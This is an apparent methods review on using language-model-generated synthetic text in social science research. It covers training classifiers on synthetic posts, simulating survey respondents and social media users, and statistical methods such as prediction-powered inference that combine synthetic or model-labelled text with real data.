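In mental health research, real labels can be so unreliable that matching a classifier trained on them proves little. *SynSym* reports that classifiers trained only on its synthetic posts identified symptoms of depression about as well as classifiers trained on real posts, and did better after further training on real ones. The three real datasets contain between 46 and 195 examples of their rarest symptom, compared with at least 1,186 in the synthetic set. But when a mental health professional relabelled part of one real dataset, agreement with the original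 crowd workers was barely above chance (κ = 0.09). A classifier trained on such labels is a weak baseline, and the test labels are likely to be as unreliable as the training labels.

### Letting the model label the corpus

All these methods train a classifier, which the researcher may not need. In the experiments of Møller and colleagues, labeling text directly with GPT-4 matched or beat training a classifier on GPT-4's synthetic text on seven of the ten tasks. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) likewise notes that language models sometimes rival human coders and trained classifiers at sorting congressional bills and hearings into policy areas.

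Halterman gives several reasons to prefer synthetic training text anyway, the simplest of which is cost. He estimated that labelling the Manifesto Project's 1.1 million sentences with a commercial model would cost $5,500, assuming 1,000 tokens per sentence at half a cent per 1,000 tokens, whereas generating his training data cost about $2. Prices have since fallen. At the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the sarcasm study, labelling 1.1 million short posts would cost about $110, and including a long codebook in the prompt would probably raise that to several hundred. Sending many texts in one request lowers the cost further, by as much as 80% according to *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026). Cost is still a good argument against labelling millions of texts with the strongest models.

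He also argues that researchers can tune a small classifier with little compute, while every prompt change means running the language model again. That is true only if they test each prompt on the whole corpus. They can instead compare prompts on the few hundred hand-labelled texts that any method needs for validation, then label the corpus once.

The risk that a model will be withdrawn is a stronger reason to train a classifier on synthetic text. Companies change or retire commercial models with little warning, and a researcher who adds documents to a dataset every year then can't label the new ones in the same way as the old ones. A classifier trained on synthetic text keeps working after the model that wrote the text is gone, and other researchers can inspect both the classifier and its training text. But a downloadable language model also stays available, and Stoltz and colleagues recommend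 starting with small, open models for this reason. Open models aren't necessarily less accurate, either. In the hate speech comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average across the four benchmarks of any method, including the commercial models, at 81.1%.

A small classifier still has the advantage of speed on modest hardware. Zhang and colleagues measured 520 texts a second for DeBERTa on one graphics processor, 11 times as fast as the open model Qwen3-32B and 96 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6. At those speeds, a million posts would take about half an hour with DeBERTa, six hours with Qwen3-32B and two days with Claude Opus 4.6. Six hours is acceptable for a study that labels its corpus once, but the difference may determine which model is practical for a platform that checks posts as they arrive or a university without large processors.

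Some comparisons favour training on synthetic text because the model used to label text directly was weak or badly instructed. When Wagner and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to label the Swiss comments, it sometimes refused or gave inconsistent answers, and its F1 was only 0.419. Yet training on comments it had generated improved BERT. This supports Halterman's view that small models find writing text easier than classifying it, but researchers can now choose a better model.

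Instructions can make a large difference to how well models detect hate speech about newer subjects. After training on 540 synthetic texts about topics such as vaccines, masks and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.7%, up from 61.0%. GPT-4o mini scored 69.8% when labelling directly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 1% of the hateful posts about the Capitol. The definition of hate speech that Zhang and colleagues gave their judges covers race, religion, gender and similar traits, but not age, vaccination or politics. If the models that labelled directly received the same definition, they were right not to label many of these posts as hateful, and adding a sentence to the prompt might have closed much of the gap.

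A researcher who wants a small, permanent classifier can also train it on real posts labelled by a language model, an option neither sarcasm study tested. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes classifiers trained on the consensus labels of several models. These classifiers matched ones trained on human labels and sometimes beat the models that had labelled the data. The hate speech study suggests how much performance a classifier loses when it is trained on synthetic text instead. On one benchmark of real posts, the six judges reached an F1 of 82.1% by voting directly, while DeBERTa, trained on synthetic texts labelled by the same judges, reached 71.3%. Part of the 11-point gap comes from DeBERTa's size and from the team choosing the voting rule on that benchmark, but the rest probably comes from the difference between synthetic and real posts.

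### Which constructs tolerate replacement

Synthetic text replaces real text best when a construct is evident from a text's subject matter. Among the manifesto categories, it came closest to real text on culture and agriculture, where words such as "museum" and "farmer" are almost enough to determine the label. It did worst on underprivileged minority groups, a category that coders probably distinguish from welfare and equality by conventions that a short description doesn't convey. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked tasks by subjectivity. Empathy is a partial exception, since performance on it hardly fell in the tests of Møller and colleagues, but every method scored about the same on that task and none did well.

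Synthetic text works less well as training data when a label depends on context that the prompt cannot supply. A comment's stance depends on the question it answers, and Wagner and colleagues could put that question in the prompt. Condescension depends on who is speaking to whom and who has more power, so a model writing a condescending comment has to invent that relationship. In the ten-task comparison, training on synthetic text lowered the score for condescension by 0.11, a larger drop than for any other task except Danish offensive language. The score for intimacy, which also depends on the relationship between the speakers, fell by 0.08.

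Synthetic examples are worth the most when a construct is rare, but the resulting classifier is then also hardest to check. If a tenth of the posts show a construct, a few days of labelling will collect several hundred real examples, and there is little reason to replace them. If one in 200 does, finding even 50 real arrests for a test set means reading about 11,000 sentences. Testing only the sentences that the classifier flags is far quicker and gives its precision, but does not show how many arrests it missed. Augmentation is therefore the safer choice for rare constructs. Real examples found by keyword search or active learning ground the classifier in real text, and synthetic ones add forms that the search did not reach.

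## Whether synthetic text can count as observations of people

A classifier trained on synthetic text still runs on real posts, so the results describe what people wrote. Some researchers skip the real posts and analyse the synthetic text itself. They might ask a model for 1,000 replies that Republican voters would write to a post about immigration, count the hostile ones, and report the share as a finding about Republicans. The same method can produce open-ended survey answers, interviews or simulated platforms.

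The argument for counting synthetic text as observations of people has three premises: language models learned from text that people wrote; a model given a description of a group or setting reproduces that group's patterns; and if the model's output agrees with human data where researchers can check it, they can also trust it in cases they can't check.

### One model, many publics

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave the argument its best-known form. People usually treat bias in a language model as a single flaw. Argyle and colleagues reply that a model holds many biases, which correspond to the many groups whose writing it learned from, and that the right prompt can select among them. They define "algorithmic fidelity" as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human groups. A model needs repeated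 evidence on four criteria:

- Readers cannot tell its answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer from an answer the attitudes and background that the prompt described.
- The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

They set no numerical thresholds and ask instead for support across several datasets, measures and groups.

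Internet users are not a representative sample, so Argyle and colleagues propose "silicon sampling". They take the characteristics of real people in a representative survey, turn each person's into a first-person backstory, and have the model answer as that person. If V is a vote and B a backstory, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the survey supplies P(B) and the model supplies P(V | B). The method corrects who is in the sample but not what the model writes for each kind of person.

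"Out of One, Many" (Argyle et al., 2023) tested free text once, using a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. GPT-3, released in 2020, wrote matching lists from descriptions of the respondents, and 2,873 people judged 7,675 lists. They thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also guessed the writer's politics (Republican, Democrat or independent) correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, where chance is 33%, so the synthetic lists revealed somewhat less about their supposed writers. Lists this short also show little of the style that identifies longer texts as synthetic.

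Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, object that nobody built large language models to represent society. Outsiders do not know which groups' writing went into the training data, and companies then tune the models to remove the biases that the argument for synthetic data relies on. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, defend simulation but accept this point. They note that a model tuned to avoid stereotypes might make half of its simulated chief executives women, although 90% of Fortune 500 executives were men in 2024. Rossi and colleagues discuss the sociologist Christopher Bail's 2024 proposal that researchers build open models for social research. Bail also sees a chance to scale up a field that has long relied on small, unrepresentative samples. A purpose-built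 model would remove the commercial tuning, but researchers would still have to decide whose text to include.

Even a perfect record of online writing covers only what people post. This is a much bigger problem for research on the opinions of people who never post than for research on public posts. A model's training data also ends on a certain date. If opinion shifts after a scandal, real posts will reflect the change, but the model's output won't until someone retrains the model or puts the news in the prompt.

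### Whether a description brings out the right group

Argyle and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from predicting votes. They gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each respondent to a national election survey and had it predict which presidential candidate that person chose. Its predictions matched the respondents' own reports 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, although its training text ended in 2019. Its estimate of the overall Republican share was less accurate, at 47.2% for 2020 against 41.2% among the respondents.

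But the ten facts in the prompt included party and ideology. Agreement was 97% in all three years for strong partisans, whose votes a researcher could predict without a model. For independents who leaned to neither party, it was 59%, 62% and 53%, close to chance. Argyle and colleagues call this the only exception and point out that such voters are hard for anyone to predict. The prompt also revealed the least about how these people would vote.

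Models imitate people better when given much richer descriptions of them. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 project by Joon Sung Park and others that interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put each transcript in a prompt. The simulated people predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. This method grounds the model in a large amount of real data, and it requires a long interview with every person the model imitates.

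Giving a model a short description of a respondent can make its answers match that person's less well than giving it none. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, eight attributes of real American respondents, such as age, religion and income, and compared the answers with those from the same prompts without the attributes. Over more than 70,000 pairs of a respondent and a question, the attributes brought no clear overall gain and often reduced agreement with the respondents' real answers. Agreement barely changed on most questions, and most of the losses were on a few questions and among some under-represented groups. Both models are weak by current standards, so the result is stronger evidence about simulations that use weak models than about the best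 ones.

Rossi and colleagues use "segmentability" for the assumption that a model can accurately represent each group separately. A model could reproduce its training text well as a whole and still misrepresent some groups. They argue that researchers must check this assumption case by case, because models seem to reproduce the leanings of large groups but fail on smaller ones.

Simulated groups also tend to be too uniform. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Human choices vary widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always chose 19 or 20. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used a European survey on attitudes to AI. On general attitudes, the standard deviation of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers was only 54% of that of the real answers. The figure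 was 85% for GPT-4.1 mini and 133% for Grok 4.1 Fast, which also got the average wrong. On workplace uses of AI, all four models understated average support, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

Conventional prediction models trained on the real answers were even more uniform in general attitudes, with spreads of about half the real one, although they predicted individuals better than any language model did. The reason is a standard identity, in which Y is an answer and X the respondent's characteristics:

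Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The first term is the variation that the characteristics explain, and the second is the variation among people with the same characteristics. A model that gives its best guess for each person reproduces only the first. Accurate guesses about individuals are therefore not a realistic sample of them, and a researcher has to decide whether a study requires accurate guesses or a realistic sample.

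### Simulated users of X

Two related studies tested how well models imitate particular users of X in political discussions from the first half of 2023. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, June 2025) gave the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 examples of a user's earlier replies and had it answer a new post, with and without fine-tuning on real replies. The study compared these answers with what the user had written. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (February 2026) used Qwen3 8B, three earlier exchanges per user, and fine-tuning on 5,000 examples in each language. It mainly measured whether the generated replies as a set resembled the human ones, using features such as sentence structure, emotion and clusters of meaning.

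| Replies on X | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| **2025: word overlap with the user's real reply (BLEU, maximum 1)** | | |
| English | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| **2026: similarity of the whole set to human replies, by clusters of meaning (maximum 1)** | | |
| English | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.97 |

In the 2026 study, fine-tuned text was closer to human text than prompted text on every measure. A classifier that sorted replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned had F1 scores of 0.80 for English prompted replies and 0.64 for fine-tuned ones, while random guessing would score about 0.33. The prompted replies had more elaborate sentences, covered more topics and expressed more positive emotion than the human ones, so a researcher who used them to measure hostility would underestimate it.

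Fine-tuning seems much less useful in the 2025 test on German replies, where the gain was smaller than the variation between test samples. Münker and colleagues point to the amount of data, since they had collected 185,000 German replies and 17.8 million English ones, and models also see less German in their original training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because 5,000 German examples were enough in 2026, when the model was larger and the test was easier to pass. Fine-tuning can teach a model how German users write without teaching it to predict what a given user will say next, which only the 2025 test required.

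The large English gain reported in 2025 may be partly an artefact. An overlap of 0.239 is high for people replying in their own words. Münker and colleagues kept only the most active users, some of whom may repeat themselves. They tested on replies that were not in the training data, but the users who wrote them could have been. The 2026 study removed the most frequent repliers and tested on users who were not in the training data.

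Pagan and colleagues found that fine-tuning often made synthetic text easier to detect, but they fine-tuned only after adding the user's own posts to the prompt, which had probably already supplied much of the style that fine-tuning teaches. Some of their models had also never been instruction-tuned, so fine-tuning had fewer assistant-like habits to remove. Fine-tuning seems to help most when the alternative is a chat model with a short prompt.

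### Emotion in simulated conversations

Researchers who simulate a platform need replies that are realistic both as text and as responses to other posts. *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs* (Qiang, 2025) compared conversations on Reddit's world news forum with conversations written by a DeepSeek model. In one test, the model was told to stay neutral and wrote 31 replies to a neutral post. A sentiment classifier labelled 26 of them (84%) positive. In the next round, nearly every reply was positive. The test used a single starting post, and some sentiment classifiers count ordinary politeness as positive. But the skew toward positive replies is consistent with the cheerful replies in the 2026 study of X and with the shortage of negative posts that Tari and colleagues found in GPT-4o's imitations of Facebook.

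Qiang's comparison of network structure is much weaker evidence. The Reddit network had about 9,000 users and 13,000 links, with hubs, feedback loops and clusters around contentious topics. The simulated one had 400 users and 300 links, and no user ever returned to a conversation. The simulation consisted of 100 separate chains in which A replied to nobody, B to A, C to B and D to C, so it would have had 400 users, 300 links and no loops whatever the model wrote. Qiang takes the result as a limitation of language models, but the model could only have produced a realistic network if the software had let it choose whom to answer.

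Researchers can also misinterpret synthetic text by attributing human feelings to the program that generated it. Rossi and colleagues criticise a 2023 simulation of social media by Petter Törnberg and others, who explained rising toxicity partly by saying that posts from the other side upset the simulated users. A program that generates text has no feelings, so the explanation came from the researchers' ideas about people. The simulation could suggest that a certain feed makes people angrier, but researchers would still need to observe that anger in people.

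### From checked cases to unchecked ones

The best evidence that agreement carries over to new cases comes from a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and others, which Anthis and colleagues call the largest test of simulation so far. The study used 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative American samples, along with an archive of replications. GPT-4 predicted the size of each experiment's effect, and its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the real effects after adjustment for measurement error. Anthis and colleagues describe this as 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to 83% of the variance. This is still a strong result for a model given only a simple prompt.

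However, ordinary people who made the same predictions reached 0.84, so most of the effects were fairly easy to foresee. The study did not report GPT-4's accuracy on the effects that people found hard to predict, which Anthis and colleagues identify as the most useful for discovery. Accuracy also fell substantially for predictions about subgroups. Here, too, GPT-4 was predicting average effects, which is easier than writing a realistic set of individual answers.

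A model's agreement with famous results is weaker evidence than its agreement with new ones. Rossi and colleagues discuss a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. The simulation's researchers altered the scenario so that the model could not just recite the published outcome, and the simulated participants obeyed about as often as Milgram's. Rossi and colleagues argue that the model may have reproduced a widespread Western belief about obedience rather than obedience itself. Psychologists have since questioned whether experiments of that era represent human behaviour in general. Agreement with a classic finding counts against a model if new studies of people contradict that finding.

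They also raise a dilemma about novelty. Researchers trust a simulation because it matches what they already know, so a simulation that produced something surprising would look like a failure. Researchers could resolve this by collecting human data on the surprising result, but the synthetic text would then have served as a source of hypotheses rather than as evidence.

Free text widens the gap between checked and unchecked cases. A survey question has a fixed list of answers, but an open-ended answer contains details, such as how someone lost a job or why they distrust a doctor. Halterman warns that the factual content of synthetic text is imaginary, and this applies to each of these details. If 40 of 1,000 generated answers mention a delayed diagnosis, those delays never happened, and the 4% is a property of the model. Rossi and colleagues add that invented details are harder to spot in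 this use than in a factual query, because there is no fact to look up. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), which applies algorithmic fidelity to free-text answers, accepts that low fidelity makes any inference to people invalid. But fidelity is known only where someone has measured it, and *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that simulations of new social phenomena often have no human benchmark.

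Synthetic survey data can also change when the population has not. Rossi and colleagues cite work by James Bisbee and others, who found that the data varied with small changes in prompt wording and even when they sent the same prompt at different times. A check of a commercial model in May may therefore not apply to the model a researcher uses in July. A downloaded model stays the same but is still sensitive to wording.

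Whether agreement with real data holds in a new setting therefore depends on how similar that setting is to the one checked, and it can fail even when the two are close. The 2025 study of the platform X used the same model, months and general subject for English and German, yet success in one language did not carry over to the other. Münker and colleagues recommend running a simulation only in the setting where it was fitted and tested, and reporting its measured realism next to any finding.

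### Sixteen people against six models

Real data has faults as well, and a researcher with little money may have to choose between a large synthetic sample and a small, skewed human one. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, compared the two using the World Values Survey, which has at least 1,000 respondents in most countries. They chose 15 closed questions on living standards, the economy and democracy. They then prompted six models, in the local language, to answer as people of a given age, sex, class and education from Argentina, Britain, China or the United States.

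The models' average answers differed significantly from the human average in 94.4% of the 90 pairs of model and question. With samples this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the figure is a poor measure of how wrong the models were. In a more informative test, the team drew random human samples of different sizes and counted how often a sample's average was closer to the full survey's average than the synthetic average was.

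| People in the sample | Human sample closer than the models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

If a model's average answer is off by half a standard deviation of the human answers, its squared error is 0.25 times the human variance. The average of n random people has an expected squared error of 1/n times that variance, so the model's average is about as accurate as the average of four people, however many answers the model writes.

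The models' errors evidently varied between questions. An error of 0.6 standard deviations on every question would reproduce the result for two people, but 16 people would then win 98% of the time instead of 86%. Nothing in the synthetic data shows which questions had small errors and which had large ones.

Unrepresentative samples of people also did well. Ivetta and colleagues compared the models with survey subgroups such as upper-class people with only primary education, of whom there were three. The great majority of subgroups came closer than the models to the overall average more than half the time.

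The study tests averages, using one style of prompt and only closed questions. A sample of 16 answers is a poor way to learn the range of things people say, since a theme that appears in 2% of answers has a 72% chance of being absent from the sample. A model might well produce that theme, but its output could not show that 2% of people hold the view.

People's survey answers also increasingly include AI output. Ivetta and colleagues cite an estimate that about 34% of people use AI tools to help answer survey questions. A researcher who validates synthetic answers against such a survey is partly comparing model output with other model output, so the agreement will look better than it should.

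### Exploratory and confirmatory uses

Argyle and colleagues suggest using synthetic answers to pilot question wording, choose between measures, draft codebooks and plan analyses before recruiting anyone. Generating their four-word lists cost $29. Anthis and colleagues also endorse pilot and exploratory studies now, but expect complete studies only as the methods improve. Unrealistic text usually wastes time in exploratory work, where people still supply the evidence for any conclusion, but it leads to false claims about a population in confirmatory work, where the synthetic text is the evidence.

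| Use | What the text has to get right | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing analysis code | Format, length, blank and malformed answers | Run the code on a few real answers |
| Piloting a questionnaire | Which questions are ambiguous or badly ordered | A small human pilot before the full survey |
| Drafting a codebook | The range of themes | Code a random sample of real texts and count those that fit no category |
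| Estimating a share, difference or trend | The quantity itself | A random real sample from the same population, period and language |

Testing code is the safest use of synthetic text, because the text doesn't have to resemble any population's. It should still include awkward cases. When asked for four words, GPT-3 sometimes gave a long phrase, a short essay or nothing, as human respondents also do. Testing only with text from a newer model that always follows the format would miss code that breaks on a blank answer.

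A synthetic pilot can expose a question that people could read in two ways, but it is a bad guide to how many people the real survey needs. The required sample size is proportional to the variance of the answers. The standard deviation of Claude's answers on general attitudes to AI was 54% of the real one, so a researcher who relied on it would plan for 29% of the necessary respondents (0.54²), or about 100 people where 340 were needed.

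A codebook drafted from synthetic answers should stay open to revision until annotators have applied it to real ones. The model tends to write clearly about themes that are common in its training data, so the categories will look tidier than they are. As with the taxonomies of sarcasm, annotators need a "none of these" option for real answers that do not fit.

Synthetic text used in confirmatory research needs to be validated for the specific claim being made. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validation. Filling in individuals' missing answers requires each synthetic answer to match that person's own. Describing how opinion is distributed requires the average, variance and shape of the distribution to match. Comparing groups or estimating a relationship requires the synthetic and real data to give the same result.

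Anthis and colleagues add conditions for checking a model against human data. The data should be newer than the model's training text, or unpublished when the model makes its predictions, so that the model cannot have memorised the answers. Researchers should preregister the model's predictions alongside those of human experts, to show whether the model adds anything to what a specialist would guess. They should also repeat the analysis with other prompts and models, and report results that disagree.

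No human data can exist on the effects of a policy that no government has tried. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing parts of a simulation of such a policy on people, for example whether simulated users react to a single changed post as real ones do. These tests support the parts but not their combination, so the simulation's output is a forecast and the researcher should present it as one.

For most other questions, validating synthetic text removes much of the reason to simulate. To show that synthetic replies give the right share of hostility among Republicans, a researcher needs a random sample of real replies from Republicans, and that sample already estimates the share. The synthetic text can then only make the estimate more precise.

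## Estimating population quantities from real and synthetic text together

The simplest way to gain precision from synthetic text is to add it to a real sample and analyse everything together. Suppose annotators label 200 randomly chosen real posts and find that 50 (25%) are sarcastic, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 31%. To narrow the interval, the researcher has a language model write 1,800 more posts, half of which are sarcastic.

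### Why pooling fails

The pooled share is (50 + 900) ÷ 2,000, or 47.5%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 45.3% to 49.7%. This interval is about a third as wide as the original and does not overlap it. With 18,000 synthetic posts, the estimate would be 49.7% and the interval 49.0% to 50.5%. The formula assumes that all the posts come from one population, so it accounts for sampling error but not for differences between the model's posts and the platform's. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) also warns against treating synthetic data as observed data.

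Small biases matter too. In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) write the average squared error of a purely synthetic estimate as σ² ÷ M + b², where σ² is the variance of the synthetic answers, M is their number and b is the model's bias. Only the first term shrinks as M grows. If the true share is 45% and the model's is 50%, a nominal 95% interval contains the true share 81.4% of the time with 100 synthetic answers, but only 10.9% of the time with 1,000.

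The researcher could instead give the synthetic posts less weight. The best weight for an independent synthetic estimate is

w = V_real ÷ (V_real + V_synthetic + b²),

where each V is the variance of an estimate. If the true share is 25%, w is about 1.5% in the sarcasm example, whereas pooling gives the synthetic posts a weight of 90%. Even the best weight lowers the expected squared error by only 1.5%. Finding it also requires knowing b, which the researcher can learn only by comparing synthetic posts with real ones.

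### Correcting a model's labels on real posts

A better approach lets the real labelled posts determine the estimate and uses the model's output only to reduce its variance. Statisticians introduced prediction-powered inference, the best-known version, in 2023. It combines a small set of labelled real texts with a large set of unlabelled ones, which a model labels. For a share or an average, the estimate is

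(average model label on the unlabelled texts) + (average of human label minus model label on the labelled texts).

The second term measures the model's error and removes it. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*).

Suppose the researcher has 1,800 unlabelled real posts instead of synthetic ones. On the 200 labelled posts, the model correctly flags 45 of the 50 sarcastic ones and wrongly flags 31 others, so it flags 38% of the posts when only 25% are sarcastic. It flags 40% of the unlabelled posts, so the corrected estimate is 40% + (25% − 38%), or 27%.

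| Method | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labelled real posts alone | 25.0% | 19.0% to 31.0% |
| Pooled with 1,800 synthetic posts | 47.5% | 45.3% to 49.7% |
| Corrected model labels on 1,800 real posts, full weight | 27.0% | 21.0% to 33.0% |
| Corrected model labels on 1,800 real posts, best weight | 26.0% | 21.1% to 30.9% |

The correction removes the bias, but at full weight it gains nothing in precision, even though the model is right 82% of the time. The researcher has to estimate the model's error from only 200 posts, and that adds as much noise as the extra posts remove. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ wherever they appear. For an average, the best weight is

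λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) ÷ [Var(Ŷ) × (1 + n ÷ m)],

where Y is the human label, Ŷ the model's label, n the number of labelled texts and m the number of unlabelled ones. Here λ is about 0.5, and the 200 labels become as informative as 305.

Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to regressions, such as one relating sarcasm to a user's age or party. In Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, the researcher chooses which documents annotators label and so knows each document's probability π of selection. A supervised model predicts each label from the language model's label and other information, and the researcher replaces the prediction g with

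g + (R ÷ π) × (Y − g),

where R is 1 if annotators labelled the document and 0 otherwise. If they label a tenth of the posts and call one sarcastic that the model rated 0.3, its corrected value is 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7.3. An unlabelled post with the same rating keeps 0.3. A value of 7.3 makes no sense for a single post, but the averages come out right because each labelled post stands for ten.

Correction is needed even when labels are accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time. Egami and colleagues also used an open language model and 100 human labels to estimate how common various categories were in existing datasets of about 500 texts. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

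| Task | Model's accuracy | Error, model labels uncorrected | Uncorrected 95% intervals containing the truth | Error, human labels alone | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 0.6% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 67.2% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 0% | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The corrected intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time on these tasks. Compared with human labels alone, the gain was equivalent to about 35 extra labels for misinformation and almost none for toxicity. On emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest error, but their intervals missed the true value a third of the time.

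Because the method allows unequal values of π, it also suits rare constructs. If a model flags 500 of 10,000 posts as sarcastic, annotators can label 100 flagged posts and 100 of the other 9,500. The researcher then learns much more about the flagged posts than from a random sample of 200. But each sarcastic post found among the unflagged ones counts as 95, so one or two can change the estimate considerably.

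### One synthetic text for each real one

Both of these methods correct a model's labels on texts that people wrote. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to texts that the model writes. One question it studies is whether hedging words such as "perhaps" make an online request seem more polite. Let X record whether a request contains a hedge, Y whether people judge it polite, and θ the regression coefficient that links them. Annotators have recorded X and Y for a small random share of the requests.

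GPT-4o first labels every real request, including those that people have labelled, which gives proxy labels X̂ and Ŷ. It then writes one new request for each real one. The prompt contains the real request and asks for another that has a hedge if the real one does and no hedge if it doesn't. Including the real request is a form of grounding. GPT-4o also labels the new requests, giving X̃ and Ỹ.

Generating one synthetic text from each real text makes the two correlated. If a real request is unusually curt, the synthetic one may be curt too, so its label carries some information about the real request's label. Requests generated from a single general prompt would have no such link to individual real texts.

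The next step is to write the regression as a moment condition, an equation stating that some average is zero at the true parameter value. For linear regression it is

E[ψ(X, Y; θ)] = 0, with ψ(X, Y; θ) = X(Y − Xθ).

In words, the part of Y that the regression leaves unexplained, the residual, is uncorrelated with X. Byun and colleagues do not assume that proxy or synthetic data have the same coefficient as real data. They give the proxy data a separate parameter η₁ and the synthetic data another, η₂. With s equal to 1 for texts that people labelled and 0 for the rest, the full set of conditions is:

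| Condition | Data it uses |
|---|---|
| E[s × ψ(X, Y; θ)] = 0 | Human labels on the labelled real texts |
| E[s × ψ(X̂, Ŷ; η₁)] = 0 | Proxy labels on the same texts |
| E[s × ψ(X̃, Ỹ; η₂)] = 0 | Synthetic texts written from those texts |
| E[ψ(X̂, Ŷ; η₁)] = 0 | Proxy labels on all real texts |
| E[ψ(X̃, Ỹ; η₂)] = 0 | All synthetic texts |

The target θ appears only in the condition that uses human labels, so biased synthetic text cannot change what θ means. There are five conditions for three parameters, and in a finite sample no choice of parameters makes all five averages exactly zero. The generalised method of moments, a standard technique in econometrics, chooses the parameters that minimise

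ḡᵀ W ḡ,

where ḡ is the list of sample averages and W is a matrix of weights. The first pass weights all the conditions equally, and the human labels alone determine θ. The second pass sets W to the inverse of the conditions' estimated covariance matrix. If the synthetic residuals tend to be high when the real ones are, this matrix captures the relationship, and the synthetic data begin to adjust θ.

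### Why uninformative text does no harm

The adjustment is easiest to see for a simple share, with synthetic labels as the only supplement. In large samples, the method then reduces to

θ̂ = Ȳ − β × (Z̄_labelled − Z̄_all),

where Ȳ is the share of labelled real posts that are sarcastic. Z̄_labelled is the share of sarcastic posts among the synthetic ones written from those labelled posts, and Z̄_all is the share among all the synthetic posts. The coefficient β comes from regressing the human labels on the synthetic ones.

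Suppose the model writes one synthetic post from each of the 2,000 real posts. Sarcasm appears in 52% of the synthetic posts written from the 200 labelled posts, compared with 50% of all 2,000 synthetic posts. The labelled sample therefore seems to contain slightly more sarcasm than the other posts. If β is 0.3, the estimate falls from 25% to 24.4%. The model still exaggerates the rate of sarcasm, which badly skewed the pooled estimate, but here the exaggeration cancels out in the subtraction.

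The variance of this estimate is

(Var(Y) ÷ n) × [1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N)],

where ρ is the correlation between real and synthetic labels, n the number of labelled posts and N the number of all real posts. If ρ is zero, the variance is the same as with the 200 real labels alone, so worthless synthetic text does no harm. In the example, ρ is about 0.35, the variance falls by 11%, and the synthetic posts are worth about 24 extra human labels.

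This holds only in large samples, because the researcher has to estimate β, and with few labels the noise in that estimate can outweigh the benefit. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the labelled data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20.

### Results on four text tasks

Byun and colleagues tested the method on four questions:

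- whether hedging affects how polite a request on Stack Exchange or Wikipedia seems;
- whether first-person plural pronouns such as "we" do;
- whether affirming language in a headline about global warming goes with a particular stance;
- whether a legislator's ideology predicts that a bill concerns the economy.

They ran a linear and a logistic regression for each question, eight tasks in total, and averaged the results over 200 trials. The version with synthetic text had the lowest mean squared error on all eight. The error fell most, by more than half, when labels were scarce. Its intervals were narrower on seven tasks and contained the true value about as often as they should. Synthetic data alone gave strongly biased estimates.

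Adding synthetic texts also improved on the same method with proxy labels only, even though a synthetic text written from a real one contains no new evidence about people. It works as another noisy reading of the real text by the same model. A second set of proxy labels, from a different prompt or model, might therefore help as much and would cost less to produce, but the experiments did not test this.

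A version of PPI++ that mixed proxy and synthetic data did much worse, and the synthetic data brought no gain on five tasks. The comparison gave PPI++ an advantage, since the team reported its results using the mixing weight that worked best in hindsight.

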